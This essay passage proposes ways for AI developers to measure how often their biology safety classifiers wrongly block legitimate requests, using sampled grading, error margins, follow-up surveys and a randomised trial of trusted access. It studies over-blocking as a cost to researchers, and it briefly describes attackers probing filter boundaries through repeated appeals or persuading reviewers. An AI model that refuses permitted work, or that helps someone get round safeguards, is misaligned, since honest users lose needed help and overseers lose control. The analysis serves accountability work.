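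Monitoring can quickly show that a change has gone badly wrong, but it can't rule out rare misuse. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 newly allowed requests and find nothing malicious. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the one-in-a-million rate in the example above. To rule out a rate higher than one in a million, they would have to check about three million requests and recognise every disguised malicious one.

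A developer can't take back an answer once a model has given it, so loosening safeguards first and monitoring afterwards suits topics where wrongly allowing a few answers would do limited harm. For questions about the most dangerous viruses, it would be safer to try looser rules with vetted users before extending them to the public.

### How to count wrongful restrictions

Developers could measure their mistakes much more directly than the FDA can, because they can record every request their classifiers flag.

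Suppose that a classifier flags 200,000 biology requests in a month. The developer picks 1,000 at random and removes the users' names. Three outside biologists independently read each one, without knowing how dangerous the classifier thought it was, and decide whether they would have answered it for any member of the public. The results might look like this:

| Graders who would have answered | Requests |
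|---|---|
| All three | 560 |
| Two | 80 |
| One | 70 |
| None | 290 |

By majority vote, 640 of the 1,000 blocks were wrongful, or 64%. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) = 0.03,

or three percentage points either way. The developer could publish an estimate of 128,000 wrongful blocks that month, with a range of 122,000 to 134,000.

That range is too narrow if the same people sent many of the requests. If each user in the sample sent four similar requests on average, the margin of error could be nearer five points. The rule for combining the graders' verdicts affects the estimate more than sampling error does. Counting only the requests that every grader would have answered would lower the estimate to 56%, and counting those that any grader would have answered would raise it to 71%. SecureBio and LatchBio disagreed for a similar reason,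 so a developer should publish the individual grades as well as the total.

The total also doesn't show who was blocked or what they lost. If 60 of the 640 wrongful blocks stopped professional research and the rest stopped homework or health questions, the research blocks would be 6% of the sample, with a margin of about 1.5 points. That would mean 9,000 to 15,000 wrongly blocked research requests a month. Tracking this figure separately would avoid the ambiguity in Anthropic's 85% reduction.

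Some of the 360 requests that the majority would have blocked would also have been wrongly restricted. Even if one in a hundred came from an attacker, about 356 came from honest people, and answering most of those would probably have done some good. The policy may still be right, since the graders can't tell which requests came from attackers. But the developer should report these blocks separately, as harm caused by a rule it thinks necessary, instead of counting them as correct.

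### What the sample misses

The sample can't include researchers who have stopped asking. If half of the biologists using a model give up on it, blocked research requests may fall from 12,000 a month to 6,000 even though the classifier hasn't changed. Publishing the number of biologists who still ask research questions would help reveal such a drop in users. The sample also leaves out customers whose data the developer doesn't keep, refusals by the model itself, and anything the developer filtered out of the training data.

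It also doesn't measure how much time researchers lose to each block. A developer could ask blocked researchers two weeks later what they did instead and how long it took. Those who lost the most time would probably reply more often. If 200 of 1,000 researchers answer and report losing six hours on average, the average for all 1,000 could be as low as 1.2 hours, if everyone else lost nothing. Contacting a random sample of the non-respondents again, and paying them for their time, would reduce this uncertainty.

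A randomised trial would give the best estimate of how much the restriction hinders research. The developer could approve a group of scientists for trusted access, then give it to a random half immediately and to the rest after three months. During that time, both halves would do the same research tasks, and outside judges would compare the time taken and the quality of the work. Since the developer has already judged everyone in the trial safe, the trial adds no extra risk, and if places are limited, some scientists would have had to wait anyway.

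Such a trial would need about 200 scientists, 100 in each half, to have a good chance of detecting a 20% difference in speed, assuming the standard deviation of task times is half their average. That is more than the 153 novices in the laboratory trial of AI assistance, but a large AI developer could easily afford it. The trial would show how much trusted access helps people who qualify for it. It would provide less evidence about scientists the developer turned away, and none about how many patients would have lived if a discovery had come sooner.

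### Would this help attackers?

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was holding back "sensitive details that could help bad actors get around our safeguards". If developers published exact thresholds, attackers would learn which topics to avoid and which disguises might work. They could learn the same things from appeals if reviewers explained their decisions. A persuasive liar might also talk a reviewer into lifting a block, and someone could file hundreds of slightly different appeals to find the boundary.

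These are good reasons to keep the classifier's rules and scores secret, but an attacker would learn very little about how to phrase a request from an estimate that 64% of last month's blocks were wrongful. Anthropic already publishes information that is more useful to attackers, including the subjects Fable blocks and the number of hacking attempts each tier stops. Attackers can also find the boundary without filing an appeal, by sending requests and seeing which ones are blocked.

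A developer could make it harder to probe its safeguards through appeals by requiring proof of identity, limiting how many appeals each person may file, and answering only yes or no. Refusals without reasons would frustrate honest scientists, who couldn't correct misunderstandings, and the identity check would put some of them off. These drawbacks may be worth accepting for the most dangerous topics, but the developer could explain its decisions freely for elementary biology.

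The harder problem is how outsiders can check the estimates if the rules stay secret. An independent auditor could see the rules, draw the sample and choose the graders, then publish only the results. The public would have to trust the auditor, and that trust may not be justified if the developer pays the auditor and can replace it.
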